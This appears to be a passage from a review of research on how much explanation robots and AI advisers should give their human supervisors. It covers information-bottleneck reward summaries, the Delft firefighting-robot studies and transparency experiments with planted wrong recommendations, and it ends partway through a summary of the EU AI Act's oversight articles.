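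The ranking scores are also hard to interpret on their own. A line fitted to the grid results predicts a score of 0.35 for a map with no distortion, although the formula allows scores up to 1. Someone who put the squares of the random grid in a random order would score about 0.33. People's scores followed distortion too closely for them to have been guessing, so the highest score they could get in practice was probably much lower than 1. The scores can show which maps worked better, but not how well anyone understood the reward.

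The evidence on workload is weaker. Only one of the four correlations is significant, and the p-values for the colour experiment appear to come from one-sided tests. With 45 people, two-sided tests would give about 0.11 and 0.24. Sanneman and colleagues then combined the two scenarios in each experiment and allowed for the fact that some people rate everything as more demanding. In this analysis, workload rose significantly with complexity in both experiments:

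grid: workload = 79.80 + 33.50 × complexity

colours: workload = 156.23 + 39.43 × complexity

At one bit of complexity, these lines give a workload of about 113 for the grid and 196 for the colours. This difference is larger than the increase two extra bits of complexity would have caused in the grid task. Different people did the two tasks, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a designer should look at the display before merging any groups.

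### Why the path test failed with colours

In the colour experiment, there was no significant link between distortion and how well people chose a path, even in the combined analysis (p = 0.12). Sanneman and colleagues offer two reasons. Some people found the best path by luck, even with an uninformative map. People also had to look up each sample's colour on a separate chart and carry its value to the grid where they planned the path. In the grid experiment, the map showed the values in the same squares people had to cross.

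Neither reason has been tested separately, but both are plausible. The failure matters because the path test is closer to a supervisor's job. An operator who can rank a robot's priorities still has to work out from them where the robot will go, and a more faithful summary won't necessarily help if that step is difficult.

### How a rare hazard can disappear

Sanneman and colleagues point out that informativeness doesn't account for how some prediction errors are worse than others, so they judged their maps by distortion. But the formula for making the groups still uses informativeness, and the two measures can lead to different choices about what to keep.

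In another invented example, with numbers chosen to make the disagreement clear, a robot has 100 equally likely states. Fifty have a reward of 2, 49 have a reward of 1, and one, perhaps the top of a staircase, has a reward of −20. The explanation can use only two groups.

| Groups | Bits about the reward | Mean squared error | Value given for the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2s alone; the 1s with the hazard | 1.00 | 4.32 | 0.58 |
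| The hazard alone; the 1s with the 2s | 0.08 | 0.25 | −20 |

Separating the 2s splits the states into two equal halves, which gives exactly one bit. Separating the hazard gives much less, because someone who hears "not the hazard" 99 times out of 100 seldom learns anything:

−0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.08 bits

For mean squared error, the best single value for a group is its average. The average of 49 ones and a −20 is 0.58, which gives

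(49 × 0.42² + 20.58²) ÷ 100 ≈ 4.32

Almost all of that comes from the one dangerous state. If that state has its own group, the other 99 average about 1.5, and someone relying on the explanation is never wrong by much more than half a point.

The first explanation therefore scores better on informativeness, but the second has the lower squared error. Adjusting β doesn't help, because informativeness equals complexity in each row, so any β below 1 still selects the first explanation, which hides the hazard. A supervisor who reads it would think the top of the stairs was mildly good. In mutual information, 2, 1 and −20 are just three different labels, and the distances between them don't count.

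The groups in the experiments did tend to bring similar rewards together, possibly because the researchers entered the rewards into their software in a way that indicated which values were close. That might also have kept the hazard separate, but the experiments couldn't test this because all their rewards lay between −1 and 1, which meant no square was disastrous.

Minimizing squared error can hide the hazard too. If the hazard occurred in one of 10,000 states instead of one of 100, with the rest still split about evenly between 1 and 2, hiding it would add only 0.04 to the error, while separating it would still add 0.25. A rare enough danger will count for less than an everyday difference under any measure that averages over states.

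In this example, adding a third group removes all the error and raises complexity from 1 bit to 1.07 bits. Based on the line fitted to the grid results, that would add about two points to a workload of roughly 113. The true increase may be larger, since a person has to read a third label however rare the state is. A designer could first give every state below some level of reward its own group, then let the method simplify the rest.

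Another option is to choose states by how much reward a mistake there would lose. Sanneman and Shah describe such a measure, by Amir and Amir, for deciding which parts of a robot's behaviour to show people. It is the total future reward after the best action in a state minus the total after the worst. The staircase would score highly even if the robot seldom went near it, because one wrong move there would lose so much reward. The measure relies on the robot's own estimates of future reward, so it would miss a danger the robot had underrated.

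### Fitting the trade-off to one person

Sanneman and colleagues suggest that a designer could start from the highest workload a user can accept, find the complexity that produces it, and choose the groups with the least distortion at that complexity. Suppose an operator's workload should not exceed 130 on the scale used in the experiments. On the line for the grid task, that workload corresponds to a complexity of (130 − 79.8) ÷ 33.5, or about 1.5 bits, slightly less than that of three equal-sized groups. An operator whose ratings were always 20 points higher would reach 130 at about 0.9 bits, slightly less than the complexity of two equal-sized groups.

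The same limit would rule out every explanation in the colour task, where the average person starts at 156. A system would therefore need ratings from each person at several levels of complexity for each task, because it couldn't reuse one measurement across tasks. The experiments collected two ratings from each person. The analysis gave people different starting points but assumed complexity affected them all equally.

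In the conference version of the paper, Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2024) warn that an explanation could become so simple that it gets harder to interpret, which would increase workload again.

The formula also leaves out what the person already knows, and neither experiment measured this. A novice and an expert who can cope with the same workload would get the same groups, even if the expert needed only the one fact that had changed since yesterday. To adapt to knowledge, the method would have to count only information new to the recipient, which would require a user model like those in the broadband system or the board-game tutor.

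People also need different facts for different jobs. *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations* (2024), a thesis on teaching people an agent's reward function by example, mentions a self-driving car whose decisions must be clear to the engineers who certify it, its passengers and the drivers around it. A coarser version of the engineer's explanation may not contain what a nearby driver needs. Similarly, Sanneman and colleagues acknowledge that their trade-off alone can't serve users who care about different features.

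Another question is who sets the level of detail. Users could choose it themselves, but a company might impose detailed explanations that its staff find exhausting. Because users can't see what a coarse setting hides, the protected group for hazards would have to remain at every setting.

There doesn't seem to be a published study that fits β, or the level of complexity, to the individual who receives an explanation. Even in other uses of the method, people usually choose β by trial and error, according to Wu, Fischer and colleagues, in *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck*, who show that a bad choice can prevent the method from learning anything. (They attach β to informativeness instead of complexity, so in their version a larger β keeps more detail.)

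Some later work comes close. In *Human-Guided Complexity-Controlled Abstractions*, people choose how complex a neural network's internal representations should be, but the aim is to help the network learn a new task from little data. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot arm that tells people which features of its reward are still poorly specified, so they can give it more useful demonstrations. The robot picks those features based on gaps in its own learning, whereas fitting β would mean picking them to suit the listener.

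A direct test wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could show each person all five levels of complexity on practice grids and estimate which level works best for that person. They could then use new grids to compare that level with the one that suits the average person. The new grids should include at least one square that everyone must avoid.

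## A firefighting robot whose explanations to its supervisor grow shorter

An agent can set the level of detail without measuring anything about the person if it assumes that people need less explanation each time the same situation comes up. Ibanez (2024), in *How do adaptive explanations that become more abstract over time*, tested this rule on 40 students who supervised a simulated firefighting robot. The work is a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology (TU Delft), not a peer-reviewed paper, but it directly studies the effect of giving a supervisor less and less information.

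The robot, called Brutus, searched a burning office building for 11 victims, and each student had 15 minutes to help it bring them out. Brutus could carry mildly injured people alone but needed human firefighters for the critically injured. Four kinds of decision came up:

- whether to keep rescuing people or switch to fighting the fire
- whether to put out a fire first or evacuate first, when a mildly injured person was in a burning room
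- whether to send firefighters in to find the source of the fire
- whether to send them in for a critically injured victim

Brutus predicted a "moral sensitivity" score for each decision. If the score was above 4.1, it asked the student to decide, and otherwise it decided for itself. The student could overrule this allocation by taking a decision from the robot or handing one back.

Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, used a later version of the task and give the formulas behind their robots' predictions, which they fitted to ratings from 54 people. For sending a firefighter to a critically injured victim, the formula is

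sensitivity = 6.47 − 0.050R − 1.91T − 0.48D

Here *R* is the number of minutes until the building may collapse. *T* is 1 if the temperature is below the safety limit and 0 if it is above, and *D* is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire and 0 otherwise. If the temperature is above the limit and the victim is far from the source, the sensitivity is 3.47 with 60 minutes left, so a robot with Ibanez's threshold would decide alone. With 40 minutes left, the sensitivity is 4.47, and the robot would ask its supervisor.

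### How the messages shrank

In each message, Brutus told the student what decision had to be made, who should make it and why. A bar chart under the text showed how much each feature of the situation had raised or lowered the predicted sensitivity. Half of the students got the full text and chart every time, while the other half got shorter text and a simpler chart as the same kind of decision recurred. The table shows how the message about switching tactics changed. Its lengths count each filled-in number as one word.

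| Earlier occurrences | Length | Time since the deployment began | Reason for asking the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 words | Given | Sensitivity is above the threshold |
| 1 | 54 words | Given | Sensitivity is above the threshold |
| 2 | 25 words | Given | Sensitivity, with no mention of the threshold |
| 4 | 24 words | Left out | Sensitivity is above the threshold |
| 6 | 17 words | Left out | Sensitivity, with no mention of the threshold |

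The chart went through four stages, from full detail to very little.

Ibanez reasoned that detailed explanations become redundant as people get used to a task, and may then overload them. That is plausible for the parts of a message that never change. By the seventh decision, a student knows that they can hand the choice back. But a student can't know from earlier messages a number that changes each time, such as how long the deployment has lasted or how long the bars in the chart are. The robot's shortest message left out the elapsed time, which was new, but kept "Take your time", which the student had already read six times.

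The omission probably did little harm in this task, because the screen always showed a countdown to the building's collapse. Students could work out the elapsed time from the countdown, but only if they remembered its value when the deployment began.

The experiment tested a milder shortening than the table suggests, because few students can have seen much of the shortest messages. *Explainable AI for Human Supervision over Firefighting Robots* (Pietroianu, 2024), another bachelor's thesis on Brutus, reports an average of 0.80 interventions per person for the full explanation, or 6% of allocation decisions, which implies about 13 decisions each. The shortest message appeared only when the same kind of decision came up for the seventh time, so someone who faced 13 decisions could have reached it for at most one of the four kinds. In the 2025 version of the task, the question about tactics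 came up only four times. If the 2024 version had the same schedule, no student saw the tactics messages that left out the elapsed time.

The robot also shortened its explanations according to the number of repetitions, without checking what the student knew. A student who had skipped every earlier message got the same short one as a student who had studied them all, and a professional firefighter would have started with the longest. The pairs in Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark's experiment also shortened their descriptions, but they did so as they repeatedly agreed on which figure they meant. Clicking "continue" or "switch" shows that a supervisor has made a choice, but not that they understood why they were asked to make it.

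### What 40 students can show

Ibanez measured students' trust in the robot's ability, their trust in its morality, and their satisfaction with its explanations. The software recorded how often students overruled the robot's choice of who should decide.

| | Full explanation every time | Shrinking explanation | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in ability (0 to 7) | 5.38 | 5.53 | 0.68 |
| Trust in morality (0 to 7) | 5.32 | 5.73 | 0.75 |
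| Explanation satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.89 | 3.82 | 0.73 |
| Interventions, as a share of allocation decisions | 6.0% | 2.85% | 0.25 |

None of the differences is significant. Ibanez suggests the two kinds of explanation may be equally effective, but 20 people per group are too few to establish that. Ibanez also contrasts the result with the cooking robot's gains, though in that experiment the researchers already knew who was a novice.

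The last row matters most for supervision. It shows that the intervention rate fell by half, but the absolute difference is small. Pietroianu's figures imply that the 20 people with the full explanation intervened 16 times in total. More than half of them never intervened, and nobody did so more than three times. If the other group faced as many decisions, it intervened about eight times, so three or four unusually active students could account for the whole difference.

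A larger experiment could settle whether the drop is real. The usual starting point is the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores:

d = (0.060 − 0.0285) ÷ 0.0756 ≈ 0.42

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 90 people

With 20 people per group, Ibanez had roughly a one in four chance of detecting the difference. The figure of 90 is rough, because the formula assumes scores that spread evenly around an average, and many of these scores were zero. The estimate of *d* is also uncertain, and if the true difference is half as large, each group would need about 360 people.

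The comparison may also not have been randomized. Pietroianu's results for the full explanation match Ibanez's so closely that the two theses almost certainly used the same 20 people. The one clear mismatch, in moral trust, disappears if Pietroianu counted one person's missing score as zero. Pietroianu explains that data for this version was collected first because other studies would use it too. That is hard to reconcile with Ibanez's statement that students were assigned to explanations at random. Ibanez found no significant differences between the groups in age, education, gaming experience or attitudes to risk and technology, but groups recruited at different times can differ in ways that nobody measured.

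### What a low intervention rate means

If shorter messages halved the number of interventions, the supervisor might be intervening less because they have good reason to trust the robot. But they might also have stopped reading the messages, or the messages might have left out a fact that would have alarmed them.

The two theses draw opposite conclusions from the same measure, how often people intervened. Ibanez attributes the low intervention rate in both groups to students' trust in the robot and satisfaction with its explanations. Pietroianu compared the bar chart with a written version of the same information and counted more interventions with the text, 1.10 per person against 0.80. Pietroianu took the higher number as a sign that people were more engaged and vigilant, but did not test whether the difference was significant.

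To choose between these readings, a researcher has to know whether the robot ever allocated a decision wrongly. Ibanez neither planted wrong allocations nor reported any, and the threshold made them unlikely. When Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman developed their version, they asked people how comfortable they would be with an artificial agent making each decision. On average, people became uncomfortable at a sensitivity of 4.2, and Ibanez's robot kept only decisions up to 4.1. By that standard, a perfect supervisor would have taken over almost no decisions, so the drop from 6% to 2.85% could even be an improvement.

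The rate also counts two opposite acts as interventions. Students increase human control when they take a decision away from the robot and reduce it when they hand a delicate one back. Shorter messages might discourage one act and encourage the other without changing the total.

In *Explainable AI for human supervision over firefighting robots*, a poster about the same robot, Negrila suggests that a higher threshold would allow a better study of trust. Verhagen and colleagues included a higher threshold in their 2025 experiment, in which each of 72 participants supervised two robots. One robot handed over decisions above 3.5, and the other only those above 5.0. The second robot therefore kept decisions between 4.2 and 5.0 that it should have handed over by the comfort standard. Participants took over only 27% of them.

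That percentage is more informative about supervision than Ibanez's, because it is a share of only the decisions that called for a person to step in. The researchers acknowledge that their standard for those decisions is imperfect, because it reflects people's average comfort and nobody can say for certain which decisions a robot should leave to humans. It also doesn't show whether the robot then chose badly. But the participants weren't watching very closely. Only 53% noticed a difference between the robots, even though one left 71% of the decisions to people and the other left 19%.

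### Which information changed what supervisors did

The 2025 experiment also suggests why shortening the messages made so little difference. Every participant received a basic message with the situation, the options and the predicted sensitivity. A third received only this message, a third also saw the bar chart, and the rest also saw a chart-like display of each option's possible good and bad consequences.

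People overruled the robots about as often with the bar chart as without it. They did so significantly more often when they saw the consequences, mainly by making the decisions themselves. With the more independent robot, these takeovers became more common once the decision's sensitivity passed 4.1, roughly the level at which people should take over under the comfort standard. With the bar chart or the basic message, the takeover rate did not change with sensitivity.

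The chart may still have affected why people stepped in. The researchers interviewed 22 participants about why they took over decisions from the robot. People who had seen the chart mentioned human control or responsibility four times and those who had seen the consequences mentioned it five times, but those with the basic message did not mention it. One person in that last group had not understood how the robot calculated sensitivity, so they judged each situation independently.

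If supervisors overrule a robot about as often with no chart as with a full one, gradually simplifying the chart is unlikely to change much. Ibanez offered a similar explanation, suggesting that a difference might have appeared if the comparison message had been plainer and had no chart. The 2025 results suggest another test, in which the robot would shorten its list of consequences with repetition. This would be riskier, because a supervisor who no longer saw that an exit might become blocked could stop taking over the decisions that matter. Verhagen's doctoral dissertation, *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (2026), which includes the 2025 experiment, lists adaptive agents among the subjects for future work.

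### Adapting to trust, workload and performance

The Delft researchers had already tried adapting explanations to a person's estimated trust, workload or performance instead of to a count. In *Personalized Agent Explanations for Human-Agent Teamwork*, Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues (2023) had 60 people spend up to eight minutes rescuing victims with a robot. Whenever the robot found a victim or an obstacle, it made a suggestion and gave reasons. It varied the reasons at random for 15 people and adjusted them to one of the three estimates for each of the other three groups of 15.

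| Robot adapted to | It gave more reasoning when | Significant differences from random variation |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | The person rejected more suggestions | Higher trust (p = 0.041) |
| Workload | Workload seemed low | Higher trust, 3.77 against 3.43 (p = 0.028) |
| Performance | The score fell behind the predicted one | Higher satisfaction, 4.23 against 3.74 (p = 0.006); lower score, 19.2 against 25.0 (p = 0.025) |

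The researchers think the score fell because the people who were doing worst got the most to read, and reading took time. A team that lost time reading could then fall further behind and get still more text. Ibanez's rule avoids this because the messages only ever get shorter. The people whose scores suffered were still more satisfied with the explanations than the people who did better without them.

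These results need repeating. Comparing three groups with the random version on five outcomes takes 15 tests, and the paper mentions no correction for running so many. None of the four significant results would remain significant under the strictest common correction.

Adapting to trust also has a drawback when the person is a supervisor. If the robot treats every rejected suggestion as a loss of trust, it will argue hardest with a supervisor who keeps turning down bad suggestions.

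### Experienced gamers and beginners

In a Delft master's thesis, *Exploring the effect of the information amount in explanation*, Zhou (2023) tested whether experienced gamers and beginners need different amounts of explanation. Forty-two people did two search-and-rescue tasks, one with short messages from a robot and one with long ones. In a short message, the robot might report a large rock at a room and suggest removing it together. The long version added whether the robot could manage alone, how many seconds working together would save and what the robot would do next.

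Zhou sorted the participants into 14 beginners, 16 intermediate players and 12 experts, based on how often they played games and how well they did in a practice round. If adaptation were worthwhile here, which version worked better should have depended on the group. Zhou found no significant dependence of this kind for workload (p = 0.23), score (p = 0.41), satisfaction (p = 0.37) or trust (p = 0.08). The groups were small, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

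Zhou expected experts to do better with more information and beginners with less, reasoning that practised gamers can take in more at once. The cooking robot's designers had assumed the reverse. Both assumptions can be reasonable because they concern different kinds of expertise. Someone who knows what a whisk is doesn't need it described, but someone who reads a busy screen quickly can use extra facts. Zhou's experts were better at reading a busy screen, but everyone in the experiment was new to the robot. A designer who wants to adapt explanations to expertise therefore has to decide first whether users lack knowledge or lack time to read.

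### Better ratings without better teamwork

Another Delft master's thesis, *The Influence of Adapting an Agent's Explanation Style* (Kap, 2022), changed the style of the explanations instead of the amount. The 46 participants led a simulated search-and-rescue team, making decisions while robots explored a disaster site. Half got explanations in styles matched to the leader's role, and the other half got styles picked at random.

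In an earlier survey, people ranked the same explanation style first in every situation, although Kap had expected their preferences to vary. This style names the most important factor behind the robot's action or advice. To have something to adapt, Kap made the robots alternate between it and the runner-up, which was a statement of confidence for advice and a contrastive explanation for the robots' own actions. The matching was therefore not very personal, and the experiment may show only that people like popular styles better than random ones.

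| | Random styles | Matched styles | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.84 | 5.32 | 0.016 |
| Felt they understood the robots (1 to 7) | 5.33 | 5.99 | 0.006 |
| Explanation satisfaction (1 to 7) | 5.07 | 5.87 | 0.046 |
| Survivors saved | 34.4% | 36.2% | 0.43 |
| Situation awareness (0 to 100) | 82.1 | 83.9 | 0.46 |

All three ratings rose, but the teams didn't save significantly more survivors. Situation awareness, which is how well someone knows what is happening and what will happen next, didn't differ significantly either. Kap measured it by pausing the task and asking where the robot was, what it was doing and what it would do next. The marking was generous, so a stricter test might have found a difference. A participant who placed the robot at (15, 15) when it was at (30, 30) still got six points out of 10, and everyone scored above 60 overall.

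Participants with the matched styles trusted the robots more but followed their advice less often, on average 4.70 times compared with 6.17 (p = 0.038). Kap suggests that they understood the advice better and so made more informed decisions. That would be a gain for a team leader if the advice they rejected was worse than the advice they followed. Researchers can't tell whether it was by counting accepted advice, unless they include some advice that they know to be wrong. Similarly, Ibanez's count of interventions can't show whether her students missed a problem.

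## Operators who must catch an agent's bad advice

Researchers can test whether supervisors notice bad advice by planting some and counting how often people reject it. Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) did this in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, using a simulated military task in which each participant directed several kinds of unmanned vehicle. For every mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered another as a backup, and the participant chose between them.

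Each person completed 24 missions, eight at each of three levels of explanation. At the lowest level, the agent gave only the plan, such as which boat should search which sector. The middle level added the agent's reasoning about factors such as speed and coverage, shown in text and a chart. The highest level was meant to add the expected outcome and its uncertainty, such as the unknown effect of fog on a vehicle's speed. Researchers in this field use "transparency" to mean how much an agent reveals about its actions, reasons and expectations.

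At every level, the recommended plan was wrong in three of the eight missions because of outside information, such as an intelligence report or the commander's intentions. Participants received four messages before each mission, two of them relevant, according to *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency. The supporting information the agent displayed was always accurate. Suppose the agent chose a boat for its speed, but a message had said that the commander wanted a quiet approach. An operator who could see why the agent chose the boat would have a good reason to choose the other plan.

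The table shows the results Bhaskara reports. The figures for the plan alone come from subtracting the reported gains, and the last column averages the other two, weighted by the ratio of five correct plans to three wrong ones.

| What the operator saw | Correct plans accepted | Wrong plans rejected | All plans judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plan and reasoning | 87% | 67% | 80% |
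| Plan, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Someone who accepted every recommendation would have been right 63% of the time, and people who saw only the plan did little better. Seeing the reasoning helped people accept good plans and reject bad ones, while the information about uncertainty mainly helped them reject bad ones.

Mercado and colleagues found no increase in workload or response time at the higher levels, and concluded that the benefits came without additional drawbacks. They could have missed a small increase, but the improvement in rejecting bad plans was large enough to justify one.

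### What planted errors reveal

Because the researchers planted the error, they know what the operator needed to notice. If operators miss it more often when the agent leaves out a piece of information, the difference is a direct measure of under-informing. Each person sees only three wrong plans at each level, so the researchers can't say much about any individual, but they can compare the averages.

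Participants accepted 33% of the wrong plans when the interface left out uncertainty and 19% when it included it, yet they rated the two versions about equally usable. A questionnaire alone would have missed this important difference, because people can't mark an explanation down for omitting a fact they don't know exists.

The researchers also had to report acceptance and rejection separately, because a person who accepts every plan gets all the good ones right but catches no bad ones, and rejecting every plan has the opposite result. Ibanez didn't make this distinction when reporting intervention rates from the Delft firefighting experiment.

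### When more detail helps and when it confuses

Later experiments gave mixed results on the value of the highest level. Stowers and colleagues (2016) separated uncertainty from expected outcomes, which Mercado and colleagues had combined. In *Humans and Autonomy*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017) write that performance improved overall when the agent stated its uncertainty, most clearly in the rejection of wrong plans. However, Bhaskara notes that usability ratings were lowest with this information, and that Stowers and colleagues did not report whether the difference was significant. If the difference was real, a designer who relied on those ratings would have removed information that helped people catch mistakes.

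More information can also make supervision worse. Wright and colleagues (2016) had people guide a convoy while an agent recommended route changes. When the agent added its reason, such as dense fog in the area, people accepted fewer wrong recommendations. When it also said how long ago the fog report had arrived, that benefit disappeared. Bhaskara notes that the report's age seemed to create ambiguity. An operator who learns that a fog report is an hour old still has to guess whether the fog has cleared.

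The two kinds of extra information differ in how easily an operator can use them. An operator who reads "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed" can see a weak point in the plan. An expert in local weather might also see one from the age of a report, but the same detail could leave anyone else less sure about both good and bad recommendations. This would be a reason to adapt the explanation to what the operator knows, though Wright and colleagues did not test it.

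A general statement of confidence may not be enough either. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use, but automation confidence information does not* (2024) reports an experiment with an adviser that was right 75% of the time. People used its advice more accurately when they could see how it had made its calculations, but information about its confidence did not help.

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments on work where a wrong decision could endanger people, such as aviation, nuclear power and military operations. Performance tended to improve with greater agent transparency, without added workload, when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised it, but the results varied with the task and the display. The review recorded whether each outcome improved, declined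 or stayed the same, and didn't calculate an average effect. It therefore can't show how much an extra sentence of explanation helps, or whether it leads operators to reject more bad advice.

### Accepting more good advice without catching more bad advice

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) provides the most careful recent evidence on that question. In its two experiments, with 73 and 88 students, an adviser called the Recommender suggested one of two unmanned vehicles for each mission. The best vehicle depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect it. The weight of each factor varied by mission, and conditions such as rain could change a vehicle's scores.

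The Recommender was wrong in 20% of missions because it had left out a condition or miscalculated its effect. The short explanation showed how much weight it gave to each of the three capabilities. The full explanation also showed which vehicle it rated higher on each capability, with a graph of the conditions it had counted and the points it had added or subtracted. If it had left out rain, the rain symbol was missing from the graph, so an operator could find the mistake by comparing the graph with the map. The experiment also included some missions in which the Recommender made a mistake but still chose the right vehicle, so that operators couldn't simply reject its advice whenever they saw an error.

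In the first experiment, people accepted 92% of the correct recommendations with the full explanation and 88% with the short one. The full explanation did not significantly improve their rejection of wrong recommendations, and they rejected slightly fewer on average with it. The second experiment gave a similar result, except that people made correct decisions faster with the full explanation. Letting people choose the level of explanation for each mission didn't improve their accuracy. They asked for the full explanation 41% of the time.

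Tatasciore and colleagues then combined these two experiments with four of their earlier ones. Across all six, the full explanation made people's decisions more accurate overall, reduced their workload and increased their trust. It also made them more inclined to agree with the Recommender, and it did not make them significantly better at rejecting wrong advice.

Accuracy can improve in this way because of how researchers calculate it. They use two measures from signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from a general tendency to give one answer:

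sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −[z(H) + z(F)] ÷ 2

*H* is the share of correct advice that the person accepts, and *F* is the share of wrong advice they accept. The function *z* converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve. A higher d′ means the person is better at telling correct advice from wrong advice, and a negative *c* means they are biased towards accepting advice.

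Suppose an operator accepts 30% of wrong advice (an invented figure) with either explanation, but accepts 92% of correct advice with the full explanation and 88% with the short one. The operator has higher sensitivity with the full explanation (a d′ of 1.93 instead of 1.70) and a stronger bias (−0.44 instead of −0.33), but catches 70% of the mistakes in both cases. A designer whose main concern is a disastrous recommendation should therefore check how often operators reject wrong advice, not just their overall accuracy.

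The evidence is less precise for rejecting wrong recommendations than for accepting correct ones, because each person saw only ten wrong recommendations in each condition and 40 correct ones. The pooled result makes an average gain in catching errors as large as the 26 points in the Mercado experiment look unlikely in this task, but the full explanation could still have had some effect.

The results may differ partly because the mistakes came from different places. In the Mercado experiment, the displayed information was accurate, and the operator had a separate message that the agent had not taken into account. In the Tatasciore experiments, the explanation repeated the Recommender's mistakes. The graph could put a green border around the wrong vehicle's bar, which might persuade anyone who didn't check it against the map. The Recommender was also wrong less often than the Mercado agent,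 in one mission out of five compared with three out of eight, so people had less reason to check.

Hiding an agent's recommendation may make people examine the evidence more closely without improving their decisions. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tested a version of this approach in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025). People seemed to examine the additional information more closely when they had no recommendation, but that information improved their decisions only when a recommendation came with it. They also decided faster and more accurately with recommendations.

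### Do experienced operators need less?

These experiments don't show whether experts could safely receive shorter explanations. Tatasciore and colleagues used students who had trained for the task but were still improving, and they note that experts might choose explanations differently. Barnes and colleagues report that gaming experience, spatial ability and confidence in one's control of attention repeatedly affected how people worked with agents, and they conclude that decision support should suit a person's aptitudes and experience. Their findings are a reason to test adaptation, although gaming skill, as with Zhou's participants, isn't knowledge of the task.

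Some evidence from practice within a single session goes against the idea that people need less detail as they become familiar with a task. In the second Tatasciore experiment, each person completed three blocks of 50 missions. In the first block, people with the full explanation did no better than those with the short one. In the last block, those with the full explanation were better at telling good advice from bad (p = 0.03) and made correct decisions faster (p = 0.02).

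Ibanez had reasoned that detailed explanations become redundant with repetition. In this task, people may have needed practice before they could use the detail. If so, a system that shortened the graph after 100 missions would have removed detail just as people were learning to read it. The comparison in the last block involved only about 29 people per explanation, and much of the advantage came from accepting more good advice, so it doesn't show that practised operators caught more errors. But it is a good reason not to assume that people need less explanation because they have seen more messages.

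### When an explanation makes bad advice more convincing

An explanation can give people evidence against a recommendation, but it can also make the recommendation sound well founded. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, Silva, Tambwekar and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which seeing an explanation led people to trust an agent's advice blindly. The researchers wanted to know whether choosing a suitable kind of explanation for each person could reduce this.

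Participants directed a simulated self-driving car through a city on a seven-by-seven grid. At every junction, an agent suggested a direction and explained it with a sentence, a decision tree or a picture with the relevant areas highlighted. About 30% of the time, it suggested the opposite of the best direction. When it did, the explanation included an irrelevant feature, such as the weather, which participants had learned to treat as a sign of bad advice.

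In the first study, 30 people used all three kinds of explanation. They followed significantly less bad advice with sentences than with highlighted pictures (p = 0.002). They liked sentences best and decision trees least, but they were less likely to make a second mistake right after a first when they used decision trees. They did not perform noticeably better with the kind they preferred.

Every participant received an explanation at every junction, so the study can't show whether explanations increased compliance compared with none. It does show that the form of an explanation affects how much bad advice people follow. The increased tendency to agree in the Tatasciore experiments is more direct evidence that detail can encourage compliance, although those experiments compared a short explanation with a long one.

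### Balancing what people like against what helps them

Silva and colleagues then built a system that chose among the three kinds of explanation. It kept a record of how often each person had asked not to see a kind again and how often they had taken a wrong turn with it. From each record, it calculated a score for every kind:

score = −(bad outcomes × all outcomes ÷ good outcomes) ÷ number of kinds with any bad outcomes

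It converted the scores into probabilities that added up to 1. This produced one set of probabilities based on preference, P, and another based on performance, T. The system then mixed them:

balanced probability = λP + (1 − λ)T

The weight λ depended on which way a neural network predicted the person would turn. If it predicted the correct turn, λ was the probability it assigned to that turn, so preference usually counted for more. If it predicted a wrong turn, λ was 1 minus the probability it assigned to that turn, and performance counted for more.

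For example, suppose someone has seen each kind of explanation ten times. They disliked sentences twice, pictures four times and trees five times, but took three wrong turns with sentences, five with pictures and one with trees. The system would show a tree 6% of the time based on preference and 71% of the time based on performance. The balanced probability of a tree is 19% if the network predicts with 80% confidence that the person will turn the correct way, and 58% if it predicts with the same confidence that they will turn the wrong way.

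In the second study, 60 people each used the balanced system and one alternative. They followed less bad advice with the balanced system than with a system based only on their preferences (p = 0.02) or one that chose at random (p = 0.03). The preference-based system still received more favourable feedback during the task (p = 0.02). An agent that learns how to explain itself from users' approval could therefore become worse at exposing its mistakes.

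Most of the benefit may have come from considering performance, since the balanced system did not differ significantly from one that ignored preferences. It also did not differ significantly from one that gave everyone explanations in sentences. Silva and colleagues infer from the second result that balancing is no worse than giving everyone the best kind of explanation, but the study, with 60 people divided among four comparisons, was too small to establish that. As with the laptop adviser, a designer who already knew which kind of explanation worked best would have little reason to personalise it.

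The system also needed access to the right turn in order to count mistakes and predict when someone was about to make one. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that this information may be hard to obtain in the real world. A more basic problem is that an agent with this information could simply correct its wrong suggestions. The method would be more useful in training, where an instructor knows the answers and wants people to learn which explanations help them notice mistakes.

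### What EU law requires of an explanation

The European Union's AI Act (2024) turns some of these design questions into legal duties for high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and education. It exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it wouldn't cover the unmanned vehicles in these experiments. But someone who checks a program's ranking of job applicants has a task similar to that of the vehicles' operators.

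Article 13 concerns deployers, the organisations that use a system. The system must be transparent enough for them to interpret its output and use it appropriately. It must come with instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear", and relevant and comprehensible to deployers. The instructions must cover, among other things, the system's purpose, accuracy, limitations, foreseeable risks and human oversight measures. Where applicable, they must also include information that helps deployers interpret the output.

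Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable them to:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and detect and deal with anomalies
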